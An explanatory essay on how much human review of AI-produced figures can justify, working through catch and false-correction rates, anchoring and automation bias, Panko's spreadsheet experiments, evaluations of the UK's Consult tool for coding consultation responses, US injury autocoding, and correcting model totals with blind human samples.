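# Human review of AI-produced figures: what it can and cannot justify

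## What human review of an AI-produced figure is supposed to establish

Human review of an AI-produced figure means that a person looks at a number an AI system generated before an organisation publishes it or acts on it. A figure here is any number that someone gives others as information, such as a count, score, price, forecast or estimate. When organisations publish a number, they often mention the review as a reason to rely on it. The strength of that reason depends on what the reviewer could see and how often she would have noticed a mistake.

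Suppose a county wants to publish the expected repair cost of each of its 1,000 bridges. A model estimates each cost from the inspection reports. An engineer opens every estimate and can approve, change or reject it. She approves most of them unchanged. The county then puts the list on its website with the line "A qualified engineer reviewed every estimate."

In this arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, a person can approve, change or reject a system's output before anyone uses it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes it from a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system's overall operation without taking part in each decision. An engineer on the loop would watch the county's totals but open few individual estimates.

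### What an approval might mean

A resident could read the county's line as a claim that the estimate is accurate, within whatever margin the county allows. She could also read it as a promise that someone answers for the estimate and will have to explain it if the repair costs three times as much. She might expect to be able to contest the estimate and have a person look at it again. Or she might conclude only that an official with the authority to issue the estimate did so.

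The engineer can have full authority to issue an estimate that she never compared with the inspection report, so an authorised estimate can still be wrong. Laux quotes a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization that requires high-risk systems to have "a qualified human in the loop to provide authorisation of automated decisions". A county could meet that requirement without anyone finding out whether its estimates are accurate.

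A reviewer must do more than sign a figure to be answerable for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "tracing" for the condition that one can follow a system's behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. An engineer who signs without understanding how the estimate was produced gives the county someone to name as responsible, but little else. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

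A figure is hardest to contest when it comes from an opaque process, one whose steps the people relying on it cannot follow. The engineer sees an inspection report go in and a cost come out. If a resident objects, the engineer can make a fresh estimate, but she cannot point to the step where the model went wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations generated by the system guarantee neither understanding nor reliable intervention. At the least, the county would have to keep the model's original number and a record of what the engineer changed.

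Except for authorisation, a review can support these claims only if it is meaningful rather than nominal. Nominal review exists on paper but could not, or in practice does not, change the result. In a meaningful review, the reviewer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the result, and does so when it is wrong. (European data-protection lawyers make a similar distinction.) The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, gives the example of the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

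*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results in the research on oversight and set out conditions for it to work. According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (for example, not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Time affects most of these conditions. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

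Readers cannot see any of this from outside, so their trust in a figure may have little to do with its trustworthiness, which depends on how the county made and checked it. According to research that Laux cites, people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. He adds that this trust is misplaced if the oversight does not work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to draw up treatment plans. One follows the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. To justify the natural preference for the second hospital, a patient would need to know how often its doctors notice a bad plan and how often they spoil a good one.

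### What the machine's number does to the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classification. The radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewers may also accept an output they doubt, because they would face the consequences if they overrode the system and it proved right.

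Anchoring is the tendency of a number someone has already seen to pull their own estimate towards it. It can affect reviewers even when they disagree with the model. Suppose a bridge will cost £400,000 to repair, and an engineer would have estimated that from the inspection report alone. Instead, she sees the model's estimate of £250,000 first, thinks it is too low and settles on £300,000. The county logs an override, but the published figure is still £100,000 too low.

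The obvious remedy is blind review, in which the person judges the case before, or without, seeing the system's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared it with the usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's answer and then decide. They used more than 41,000 recorded human judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin lesions, faked videos and deceptive hotel reviews. They reconstructed the blind arrangement by recombining recorded decisions. In it, a person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person broke the tie, also without the AI's advice. The blind arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

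The results are less encouraging for filtering out wrong figures, though. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the blind tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In the usual arrangement, people whose own judgment was right kept to it against the AI's wrong advice in 80% of cases. Blind review did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and tiebreakers were much more likely to side with it when it was right. People also tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. These cases were choices between categories. For a repair cost, someone would first have to decide how close two numbers must be to count as agreeing.

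### The arithmetic of review

Whether review improves a set of figures depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of figures that are wrong before review. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong figures that the reviewer corrects. The false correction rate, *f*, is the share of correct figures that the reviewer makes wrong.

After the review, the wrong figures consist of those she missed, *p*(1 − *d*), and those she spoiled, (1 − *p*)*f*. The new error rate is therefore

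*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Subtracting the error rate after review from the old rate *p* leaves *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Review therefore helps only if *pd* exceeds (1 − *p*)*f*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more figures than she makes wrong.

If 5% of the county's 1,000 estimates are wrong, the reviewer has 50 errors to catch. At a false correction rate of 2%, she also makes 19 of the 950 right estimates wrong, regardless of her catch rate. The last row of the table is for a better model, with 1% of its estimates wrong.

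| Wrong before review | Catch rate | Wrong figures missed | Right figures spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 50 (5%) | 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 50 (5%) | 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 (5.4%) |
| 10 (1%) | 60% | 4 | about 20 | about 24 (2.4%) |

With a 60% catch rate, the review reduces errors by about a fifth. At 38% it leaves the number of errors unchanged, and at 30% the county would have done better to publish the model's figures unreviewed. As the last row shows, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without changing her habits, because a better model leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct figures to damage. At this false correction rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would make the list worse once fewer than about 2% of the estimates are wrong.

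*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches oversight through signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. In that theory, the share of errors a reviewer catches means little without the rate of false alarms. An engineer who rewrote every estimate, for example, would miss no errors but would also rewrite every estimate that was already correct.

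The formula treats every error as equal, so it understates the value of a reviewer who catches estimates that are off by a factor of ten but misses small slips. But we can't assume that reviewers work this way. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence for the common belief that looking over a spreadsheet catches the most serious errors.

The same rates determine what a reader learns from the word "approved". Suppose the county marks each estimate as approved unchanged or corrected, and that whenever the engineer changes a wrong estimate she gets it right. She approves a share 1 − *d* of the wrong estimates and 1 − *f* of the right ones. If those shares are equal, approval carries no information, because 5% of the approved estimates are wrong, the same share as among all the estimates before review. This happens when a reviewer approves everything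 or changes figures at random.

With a 60% catch rate, only 20 of the 951 approved estimates are wrong, or 2.1%. Even at 30%, the approved estimates are somewhat better than the original list, with 3.6% wrong. The harm in that case is in the 34 estimates the engineer changed, 19 of which are now wrong.

The county also can't judge her by how many figures she changed, because the log would show the same number of overrides whether they helped or hurt. Her 34 changes made the list worse. A colleague whose 34 changes each corrected an error would have cut the error rate to 1.6%.

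### Measuring a catch rate

The county can find out which engineer it has by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the material to measure a reviewer's catch rate. It might falsify 40 correct estimates, mix them in with the rest and count how many the engineer corrects, then restore any she missed before publishing. If she corrects 24, her measured catch rate is 60%, but with only 40 seeded errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

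Planting errors also lets reviewers estimate how many real errors remain. If the engineer finds 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors to begin with, and about 20 remain. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the method to Mills, who proposed seeding computer programs for this purpose in 1972.

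Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, because people tend to plant mistakes that are simple to define, so tests that use them can overstate how well a check works. Aurigemma and Panko therefore tested human inspectors and two error-checking programs on 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made themselves. The inspectors found 54 of the errors (56%), close to the results of experiments with planted errors. The programs usefully flagged only 0.52% of the errors they had the chance to flag, whereas some programs in an earlier study with planted errors had scored 80% or more. The people in Aurigemma and Panko's test were students and the programs' mapping functions went unused, but the gap is so wide that the choice of planted errors must account for a good part of it. An organisation that plants errors in an AI system's output has the same problem, and it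 is worse when the system's process is opaque, because nobody may know in advance what mistakes the system naturally makes.

Measuring the false correction rate requires a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. The county would need some estimates that it already knows to be right, and would count how many the engineer alters. Panko calls this difficulty the oracle problem, meaning that most complex spreadsheets have no source for the right answer other than the spreadsheet itself. For a bridge, the final repair bill would provide the right answer, but only some years later.

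### Panko's spreadsheet experiments

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent decades measuring how well people find mistakes in numerical work, and his results give a baseline from before AI. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which 60 undergraduates studying information systems inspected a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors. They first worked alone, with measures meant to keep them from rushing, and then inspected it again in 20 groups of three.

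Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) supports this interpretation. Its subjects worked only alone, and combining their results on paper in every possible group of three gave 81%.

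If three people each caught 63% of errors independently, together they would catch 95%. The groups actually caught 83%, which implies that people tend to miss the same errors. Having a second and third person review the county's list would help, but by less than multiplying the individual miss rates suggests.

People are worse at checking their own work. In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 students built a short spreadsheet to price a wall. Only 1.7% of cells contained an error, yet 38% of the spreadsheets did, because one wrong cell is enough to make the final result wrong. (If each of 25 cells has a 1.7% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.983²⁵, or about 35%.) The most common mistake was forgetting that each crew had two workers. Of 19 students who rechecked a faulty spreadsheet, three found and fixed the error. None of those with a correct spreadsheet changed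 anything.

People can make more errors when a machine makes suggestions. Panko reports a study by Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its incorrect advice.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pools nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants and reports an average error detection rate of 60%. Detection varies widely around that average. In one study Panko cites, experienced developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 10% of them found three of the errors, and nobody found all 14. Errors of omission are especially hard to detect because the inspector has to notice something that is absent. Experience doesn't help much either. In another study he cites, it made inspectors faster but didn't increase the number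 of errors they found.

The students in the 1999 experiment were overconfident about their solo inspections, and Panko thinks such overconfidence is general. People remember the errors they fix and can't count the ones they miss, so checking feels more thorough than it is. So a reviewer's honest statement that she checked a figure carefully is poor evidence of the share of errors she catches.

It is uncertain how far the 60% applies to AI-produced figures. Most of the subjects were students, and with eight errors in one spreadsheet, they met errors more often than a reviewer of a good model would. That matters because people are bad at staying alert through long stretches without errors. The inspectors could also open every cell and read the formula, while the county's engineer has only the inspection report and the model's answer. To check the answer properly, she would have to work out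 the cost again herself.

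## Counting themes in public consultations: the UK government's Consult tool

In a public consultation, a government asks anyone with an interest in a proposal to comment on it, often in their own words, and then publishes a summary. The figures in the summary are counts, such as the number of respondents who raised cost or safety. Unlike the engineer with her bridge estimates, someone checking one of these counts can read everything the machine read. But no later outcome, such as a repair bill, will show whether the count was right, and two careful people can read the same comment and disagree about its themes.

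The UK government runs 500 to 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample of the responses, draw up a list of themes, then go through every response and record which themes it mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, developed Consult to do most of this work.

### How Consult turns answers into counts

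Consult uses a language model in two main stages, according to the tool's May 2025 entry in the government's public record of its algorithms (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Consult*). In theme generation, the model goes through the answers to a question in batches, lists the topics in each batch, merges duplicates and rewords the remaining topics neutrally. In theme mapping, it takes each answer separately and picks the themes on the list that apply, which may be several or none. The count for a theme is the number of answers the model assigned to it, so a theme missing from the list has a count of zero even if many people raised it.

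People can review both stages. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's first live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received about 2,000 responses to six open questions.

Four Scottish officials reviewed Consult's proposed list of themes, along with a longer list from before the final merging and example answers for each theme (three at first, then ten after they asked for more). They could merge, split, add or rename themes. An engineer made the changes, and the group repeated the process until everyone approved. The officials found every round as hard as the last, partly because they feared they couldn't correct mistakes after signing off the list.

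Six reviewers then divided up the answers for the mapping stage. For each answer, a reviewer saw the text and the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked. The reviewer changed the ticks or left them alone, then saved the result.

### The F1 score

To compare Consult's ticks with the reviewers', Makinson and colleagues used the F1 score, a common measure of how well a system assigns labels. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's labels that also appear in the reference standard, and recall is the share of the reference standard's labels that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

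F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B for an answer, and the reviewer keeps both and adds C. Consult's precision is 1 because both its themes were kept, and its recall is 2/3 because it ticked two of the three final themes. F1 is therefore (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3), or 0.8. If Consult had ticked only A and the reviewer had added C, recall would be 1/2 and F1 would be 2/3, so one missing theme lowers F1 more when an answer has few themes.

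Consult's F1 averaged 0.76 across answers with at least one theme. Reviewers left its theme assignments unchanged for 60% of answers. If both figures cover the same answers, the 40% that reviewers changed would have an average F1 of only about 0.4, meaning reviewers often changed a large part of the assignments.

F1 stays the same if you swap the system and the reference standard, because the swap only exchanges precision and recall. It therefore measures agreement between the two, and measures accuracy only if the reviewer's labels are right, which Makinson and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed.

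### A reference standard that began as the machine's answer

The Scottish evaluation scored Consult against the ticks that reviewers saved, but the reviewers had started from Consult's own ticks. Every tick a reviewer left alone counted as correct. A reviewer who pressed "save" each time without reading anything would have given Consult a perfect F1 score of 1. Careless checking and anchoring therefore both make the tool look better.

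The Scottish reviewers clearly read the answers, since they spent longer on long ones and made more changes to them. The average rose from 0.07 changes when they spent under five seconds to 1.1 when they spent over a minute. But the median time was 23 seconds. Answers that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most adults need about 12 seconds to read. That leaves about another 12 seconds to compare the answer with a list of 10 to 18 themes, which is enough to notice a theme that looks out of place but not much time to assign themes from scratch.

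We can't work out the tool's error rate from the number of changes either. If the reviewers had the 60% catch rate that Panko found for spreadsheets and never spoiled a correct mapping, changing 40% of the mappings would imply that 67% were wrong to begin with. If they also spoiled 20% of the correct ones, it would imply 50%. (Both sums treat each mapping as simply right or wrong, which is generous to a subjective task.)

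The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some evidence on the size of the problem. It evaluates a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI. The tool had an F1 of 0.75 against people who had labelled the answers without seeing its output, and 0.93 against reviewers who edited its labels. The blind test used 11 questions and the other test used seven different ones, so easier questions or clearer themes could account for some of the gap. The evaluators name anchoring as a risk in the second test.

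There was a similar gap for the lists of themes. When people wrote their own lists, only half of the tool's themes matched one of theirs. When reviewers started from the tool's list, they kept 91% of its themes. The two comparisons again used different data, and the Department for Transport points out that some of the unmatched half may be real themes that people had missed. Seeing the tool's answer can help a reviewer notice something or can mislead her, and comparing that answer with her edited version can't distinguish the two effects.

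Makinson and colleagues defend the F1 score of 0.76 by citing an earlier evaluation in which two people reviewed the same answers. Those reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes for 62% of answers. By that standard, a tool that agrees with reviewers 60% of the time looks nearly as good as another person. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a score near 1, but it does not address anchoring, because every Consult tick that the Scottish reviewers left in place counted as agreement. If the earlier pair worked independently, anchoring could not have raised their score. They also reviewed a different consultation, which may have been easier or harder.

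The government's public record describes a test, seemingly an earlier one but possibly the same, that was less favourable to Consult. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's labels served as the reference standard. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. So two people can disagree with each other as often as the tool disagrees with an expert, even when both agree with the expert more often than the tool does.

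### Missing themes

The Scottish reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so they thought Consult's main fault was missing themes. In Panko's work, omissions were among the hardest errors to detect. If that holds here, the reviewers probably overlooked more missing themes than surplus ones, and the true imbalance is larger than in the log.

Both Consult and the reviewers could also label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason not on the list. Consult used this label 47 times, and it appeared 793 times in the reviewers' final labels. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", she also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", judging that the respondent had given a reason the list didn't cover.

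Not all of the 793 answers contain a missing theme. Reviewers told the evaluators that they sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had forgotten that a suitable theme was on the list. When they rechecked these answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had covered them. Either Consult had dropped those themes when it merged the list, or officials had dropped them when they signed it off. The officials concluded that they should have changed the first list less. The first-stage review may therefore have caused some of the errors that reviewers had to fix in the second stage.

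### Question 2 and the meaning of "near-identical"

Makinson and colleagues give the full counts for one question, which they chose because it had the fewest themes. The table shows its seven most common themes, in Consult's order.

| Theme | Consult's count | Added by reviewers | Removed by reviewers | Count after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
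| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| E | 68 | 17 | 11 | 74 |
| D | 61 | 14 | 13 | 62 |
| F | 53 | 29 | 11 | 71 |
| G | 41 | 21 | 5 | 57 |

Consult ranked theme A first, 41 answers ahead of B, but after the review B led A by 79. Reviewers removed theme A from more than a quarter of the answers Consult had assigned to it, and the counts for C and G each rose by 30% or more. But no theme moved more than one place in the ranking, and the top three themes stayed the same. The evaluation's summary describes the two sets of rankings as "near-identical".

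The evaluators care more about ranks than counts because, in their view, policy depends on which themes are more common than others. They would worry if the top theme fell to third place, but not if it stayed on top with 220 mentions rather than 300. Question 2 is a success by that standard, but an official who used Consult's counts to report the most common theme would have named the wrong one, at least by the reviewers' count. A reader can infer from the phrase "near-identical rankings" that the tool found roughly the right leading themes, but not which one led or by how much.

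Ranks can also hide large errors. After the review, the themes ranked just above and below C had 250 and 74 mentions, so C could have had anything from 75 to 249 and still come third. A few edits can also reorder themes with similar counts, such as D, E and F. Question 2 was one of the better results, too. In four of the other five questions, at least one theme moved four or five places.

The rankings are also similar partly because reviewers started from Consult's ticks. Of the 1,028 ticks they ended up with across all ten themes in Question 2, 812 were Consult's own that they had left in place. Comparing Consult's ranking with one by people who had started with blank boxes would be a much harder test of the tool.

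The Department for Transport gives a better reason not to rely on exact counts. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of responses that mention a theme is a poor guide to the share of the public that cares about it. The department's internal guidance recommends "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt".

The Department also gives users of its tool a confidence interval for each theme's share, and advises them to treat the shares as estimates. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the labelled answers and measuring how much the share varies. The interval accounts for chance in who responded, but not for the tool's mistakes. For theme A in Question 2, it would run at most from about 283 to 353 answers, and the reviewers' count of 250 is well below that range.

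### The water and benefits evaluations

Consult's next big test was the Independent Water Commission, a review of water regulation in England and Wales that received 50,114 responses in 2025. This time there were two groups of reviewers. Consult's F1 was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups' F1 with each other was 0.74. The UK government's October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives these scores in its notes. Its main text gives the more striking comparison that Consult agreed with "one or both" of the groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

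Consult could reach its 83% by matching either group, whereas the groups could reach their 55% only by matching each other. A fairer comparison is Consult's average agreement with a single group, which we can bound if both percentages describe the same answers. The groups disagreed on 45% of answers, so Consult matched exactly one of them on at most 45% and both on at least 38%. At most, it matched both on all 55% where they agreed, and exactly one on the other 28% needed to reach 83%. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between about 60% and 69%, which is 5 to 14 points above 55%, rather than 28.

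Even this advantage may not be real if the reviewers saw Consult's labels first. Neither the government, in its press release, nor the Independent Water Commission (2025), in its account of its methods, said whether they did. The Commission mentioned only a comparison with human reviewers on a sample of responses. Both groups may have worked blind, in which case the result is good evidence that Consult's labels resemble a person's. But if they edited Consult's labels, they could have produced the same result even if the tool was no better than they were.

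The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. It was much larger than the Scottish evaluation, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 reviewed answers, and all the reviewers saw Consult's labels. In the first phase, two reviewers checked each answer, and their final themes were identical 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each answer and left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, with an F1 of 0.816. The Incubator concluded that the themes Consult assigned matched the reviewers' themes more closely than the reviewers' themes matched each other.

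Suppose each reviewer accepts Consult's ticks without thinking on a random 30% of answers and judges the rest independently. Her independent choices match Consult's, or another reviewer's, 62% of the time. She then agrees with Consult on 30% + (70% × 62%) of answers, or about 73%. Two such reviewers both accept the ticks on only 9% of answers. They match on 62% of the other 91%, so they agree on about 65% of answers overall.

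Those are the two percentages the Incubator reported, yet in this example Consult is no closer to a person's independent judgment than another person is. It scores higher because both reviewers lean towards its answers and not towards each other's. I chose the inputs to produce these percentages, so they are not evidence that the reviewers actually behaved this way. But the example shows that this pattern can't establish that Consult is as good as a person.

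The two phases also used different samples, and experts gave further feedback on the themes between them. The Incubator's results for a separate set of answers, submitted through a campaign website, suggest how much such differences can matter. In the two-reviewer phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers' F1 against each other was 0.48. In the one-reviewer phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.86. Comparing that figure with the reviewers' 0.48 would make Consult look far better than people, although it scored slightly below them in the phase that measured both. The reviewers in the two-reviewer phase had seen Consult's labels and still disagreed with many of them, which is evidence that reviewers do not always follow the tool.

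The Incubator used the same edits to look for bias. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from those who did not. These similar rates suggest that the errors reviewers noticed were about equally common in both groups, but the rates could look just as similar if Consult misread disabled respondents in a way that reviewers also overlooked.

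### How much people check now

In Scotland, people checked every answer. For the water review, the government reported that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, that is enough time for about 3,400 answers, from a review with more than 50,000 responses and dozens of questions. (The Commission's policy experts did read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations individually.)

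Most of the checking for the benefits consultation took place before it closed, to help the Department decide whether to use Consult. After it closed, reviewers checked 200 answers to each of the 17 questions and left 73% unchanged. According to FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation*, the consultation received 47,983 responses. If everyone had answered every question, 200 answers would be 0.4% of the total for each. A sample of that size can be quite informative, but these reviewers again started with the themes Consult had ticked. If they had taken a random sample and ticked the themes themselves without seeing Consult's choices, the same effort would have given an independent estimate of how far each count was off.

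The Department for Transport goes further and makes formal review of the mapping optional. It thinks people's time is better spent on the list of themes, where a mistake affects every later count, and on reading answers to interpret the results. This seems sensible if the published report only describes the main themes, but less so if it includes percentages.

### What the public is told

In *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release about the Scottish trial, the UK government said that Consult produced "nearly identical results to officials" and that experts "manually reviewed every response too". The experts corrected Consult's answers, but a reader could easily think that they did their own analysis and came to the same answer. To its credit, the government also explained that people often disagree about themes, linked to the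 full evaluation and disclosed that officials would soon stop reviewing every response on major consultations.

By the time of an October 2025 press release, the claim had become that Consult was "at least as accurate and reliable as humans". The scores in the release measure agreement with reviewers, so they support a claim about accuracy only if the reviewers' labels were independent and correct.

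The entry in the algorithmic record is more cautious. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls the model's decision-making "opaque" and describes Consult as an aid whose output civil servants review and critique. The department also mentions unresolved legal concerns about the need for officials to read and consider all responses properly. But it doesn't commit officials to checking any particular share of the mappings, and "review" could mean anything from reading every answer to browsing a dashboard.

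Readers of the water review's results learn even less about the uncertainty. When asked for their most important outcome from the water system, 361 respondents who chose "other" explained their choice. The Independent Water Commission lists the top five themes in those explanations without margins of error, including climate resilience at 11%, holistic water management at 10% and regulation and accountability at 9%. Each percentage point is fewer than four answers, so edits on the scale of those in Scotland could easily change the order of these three themes.

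As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, had stopped taking new ones and planned a wider rollout in 2027. Its page for prospective users, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, still cites the Scottish F1 of 0.76 as evidence of the tool's performance.

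## Coding injury records and documents: correcting a model's totals with a random human sample

Official statisticians also sort free text into categories and count the results, and some have used models to do it for over a decade. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses a year through its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). In one example, a nurse strains her lower back trying to catch a patient who has slipped. The Bureau gives each description six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body, the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and a secondary source if there is one. It adds up these codes to produce its statistics on how people get hurt at work.

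### What the model codes and what people code

Staff assigned every code until survey year 2014, when a model assigned 26% of the occupation codes. By 2021–22 the model assigned about 92% of all codes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The model estimates how likely each possible code is. The most likely code goes into the record if the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold; otherwise, staff assign the code.

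The table's first two columns of figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, whose April 2025 update runs through 2023. The last two come from an accuracy test on older cases.

| Code | Automatic, 2022 | Automatic, 2023 | Accuracy of manual process | Accuracy of neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 83% | 89% | 68.3% | 78.6% |
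| Nature of injury | 95% | 72% | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 95% | 82% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 93% | 81% | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 92% | 84% | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 94% | 79% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The average of the six shares fell from 92% in 2022 to 81% in 2023. The Bureau gives no reason, but it adopted a new injury classification that year, and only the shares for the five injury codes fell. A model trained on a million cases under the old classification has few examples of the new one, so it is probably confident less often.

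Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics also code cases by hand when they know that circumstances have changed. In 2020, they hand-coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", and the model began coding such cases only after it had been trained on the hand-coded ones. The Bureau also screens all responses electronically. If a response fails the screening or a senior member of staff questions it, staff check it with the employer.

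### Accuracy against blind experts

Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, compared the Bureau's human coding with a neural network, a model that learns its own intermediate steps from examples. He randomly selected 1,000 cases from 2011, hid their codes and sent each to three experts in different regions. Unlike Consult's reviewers, these experts never saw a suggested answer. They coded the cases without discussing them, and the national office settled any disagreements.

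The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the Bureau's ordinary process, in which people coded each case and the codes then went through automated checks and further review. The network was trained on codes that came mostly from that same process. A model can make fewer errors than the coders it learned from because their random mistakes partly cancel out over a million cases, but it also learns the mistakes that most coders share.

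The network got the event wrong in 30% of cases when it coded every case. Some coding errors cannot be eliminated, because a job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes. Pairs of experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average.

The test is limited evidence for today's figures. The network learned from cases collected between 2011 and 2015, including other cases from the test year, so the test did not show how it would handle a new kind of injury. The Bureau also moved to a different type of network in 2021. Accuracy mostly reflects the common codes. When Measure averaged the F1 score over all occupation codes, counting rare ones as much as common ones, the network scored only 0.56.

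None of these rates measures the error in a total. If the model wrongly codes 500 injuries as falls and misses 500 real falls, its count of falls is still right. But a very accurate model's count can be far off if most of its mistakes go in one direction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a study that used labels with 90% accuracy to estimate a relationship between variables. The study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

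### Correcting the total

People can measure the net error in a model's total directly by labeling a random sample of records without seeing the model's labels. They then use the average gap between the two sets of labels to correct the total. Survey statisticians have long used such estimators, and auditors project errors from samples in a similar way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, and gave it that name.

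For the share of records in a category, let *M* be the model's share among all *N* records. In the random sample of *n* records, let *m* be the model's share and *h* the human share. The corrected share is

*M* − (*m* − *h*)

Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(*s*²/*n* + *v*/*N*)

Here *s*² is the variance of the gap between the model's label and the human label, and *v* is the variance of the model's labels. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. Because *N* is usually much larger than *n*, the first term matters most, and it is small when the model's labels and the human labels rarely differ.

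Suppose a model puts 12.0% of 100,000 injury records in the category "falls". People then code a random sample of 1,000 of those 100,000 records without seeing the model's codes. They put 10.0% of the sample in "falls", while the model put 12.5% there. The model's share is 2.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected figure for all the records is 12.0 − 2.5, or 9.5%.

The margin of error depends on how many disagreements make up the 2.5-point difference. For example, the model might add 42 records that people leave out and miss 17 that people include, for a total of 59 disagreements. If each addition counts as 1, each miss as −1 and each agreement as 0, the variance *s*² is 59/1,000 − 0.025², or about 0.058. The standard error is then about 0.76 points and the margin about 1.5 points, so the office can publish 9.5%, give or take 1.5 points.

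The model's own 12.0% is well outside that range, although the model agrees with people on 94% of records. The corrected figure also differs from the 10.0% that people found in the sample, because the model assigned "falls" slightly more often in the sample than in the full set. This suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many falls, and the correction accounts for that.

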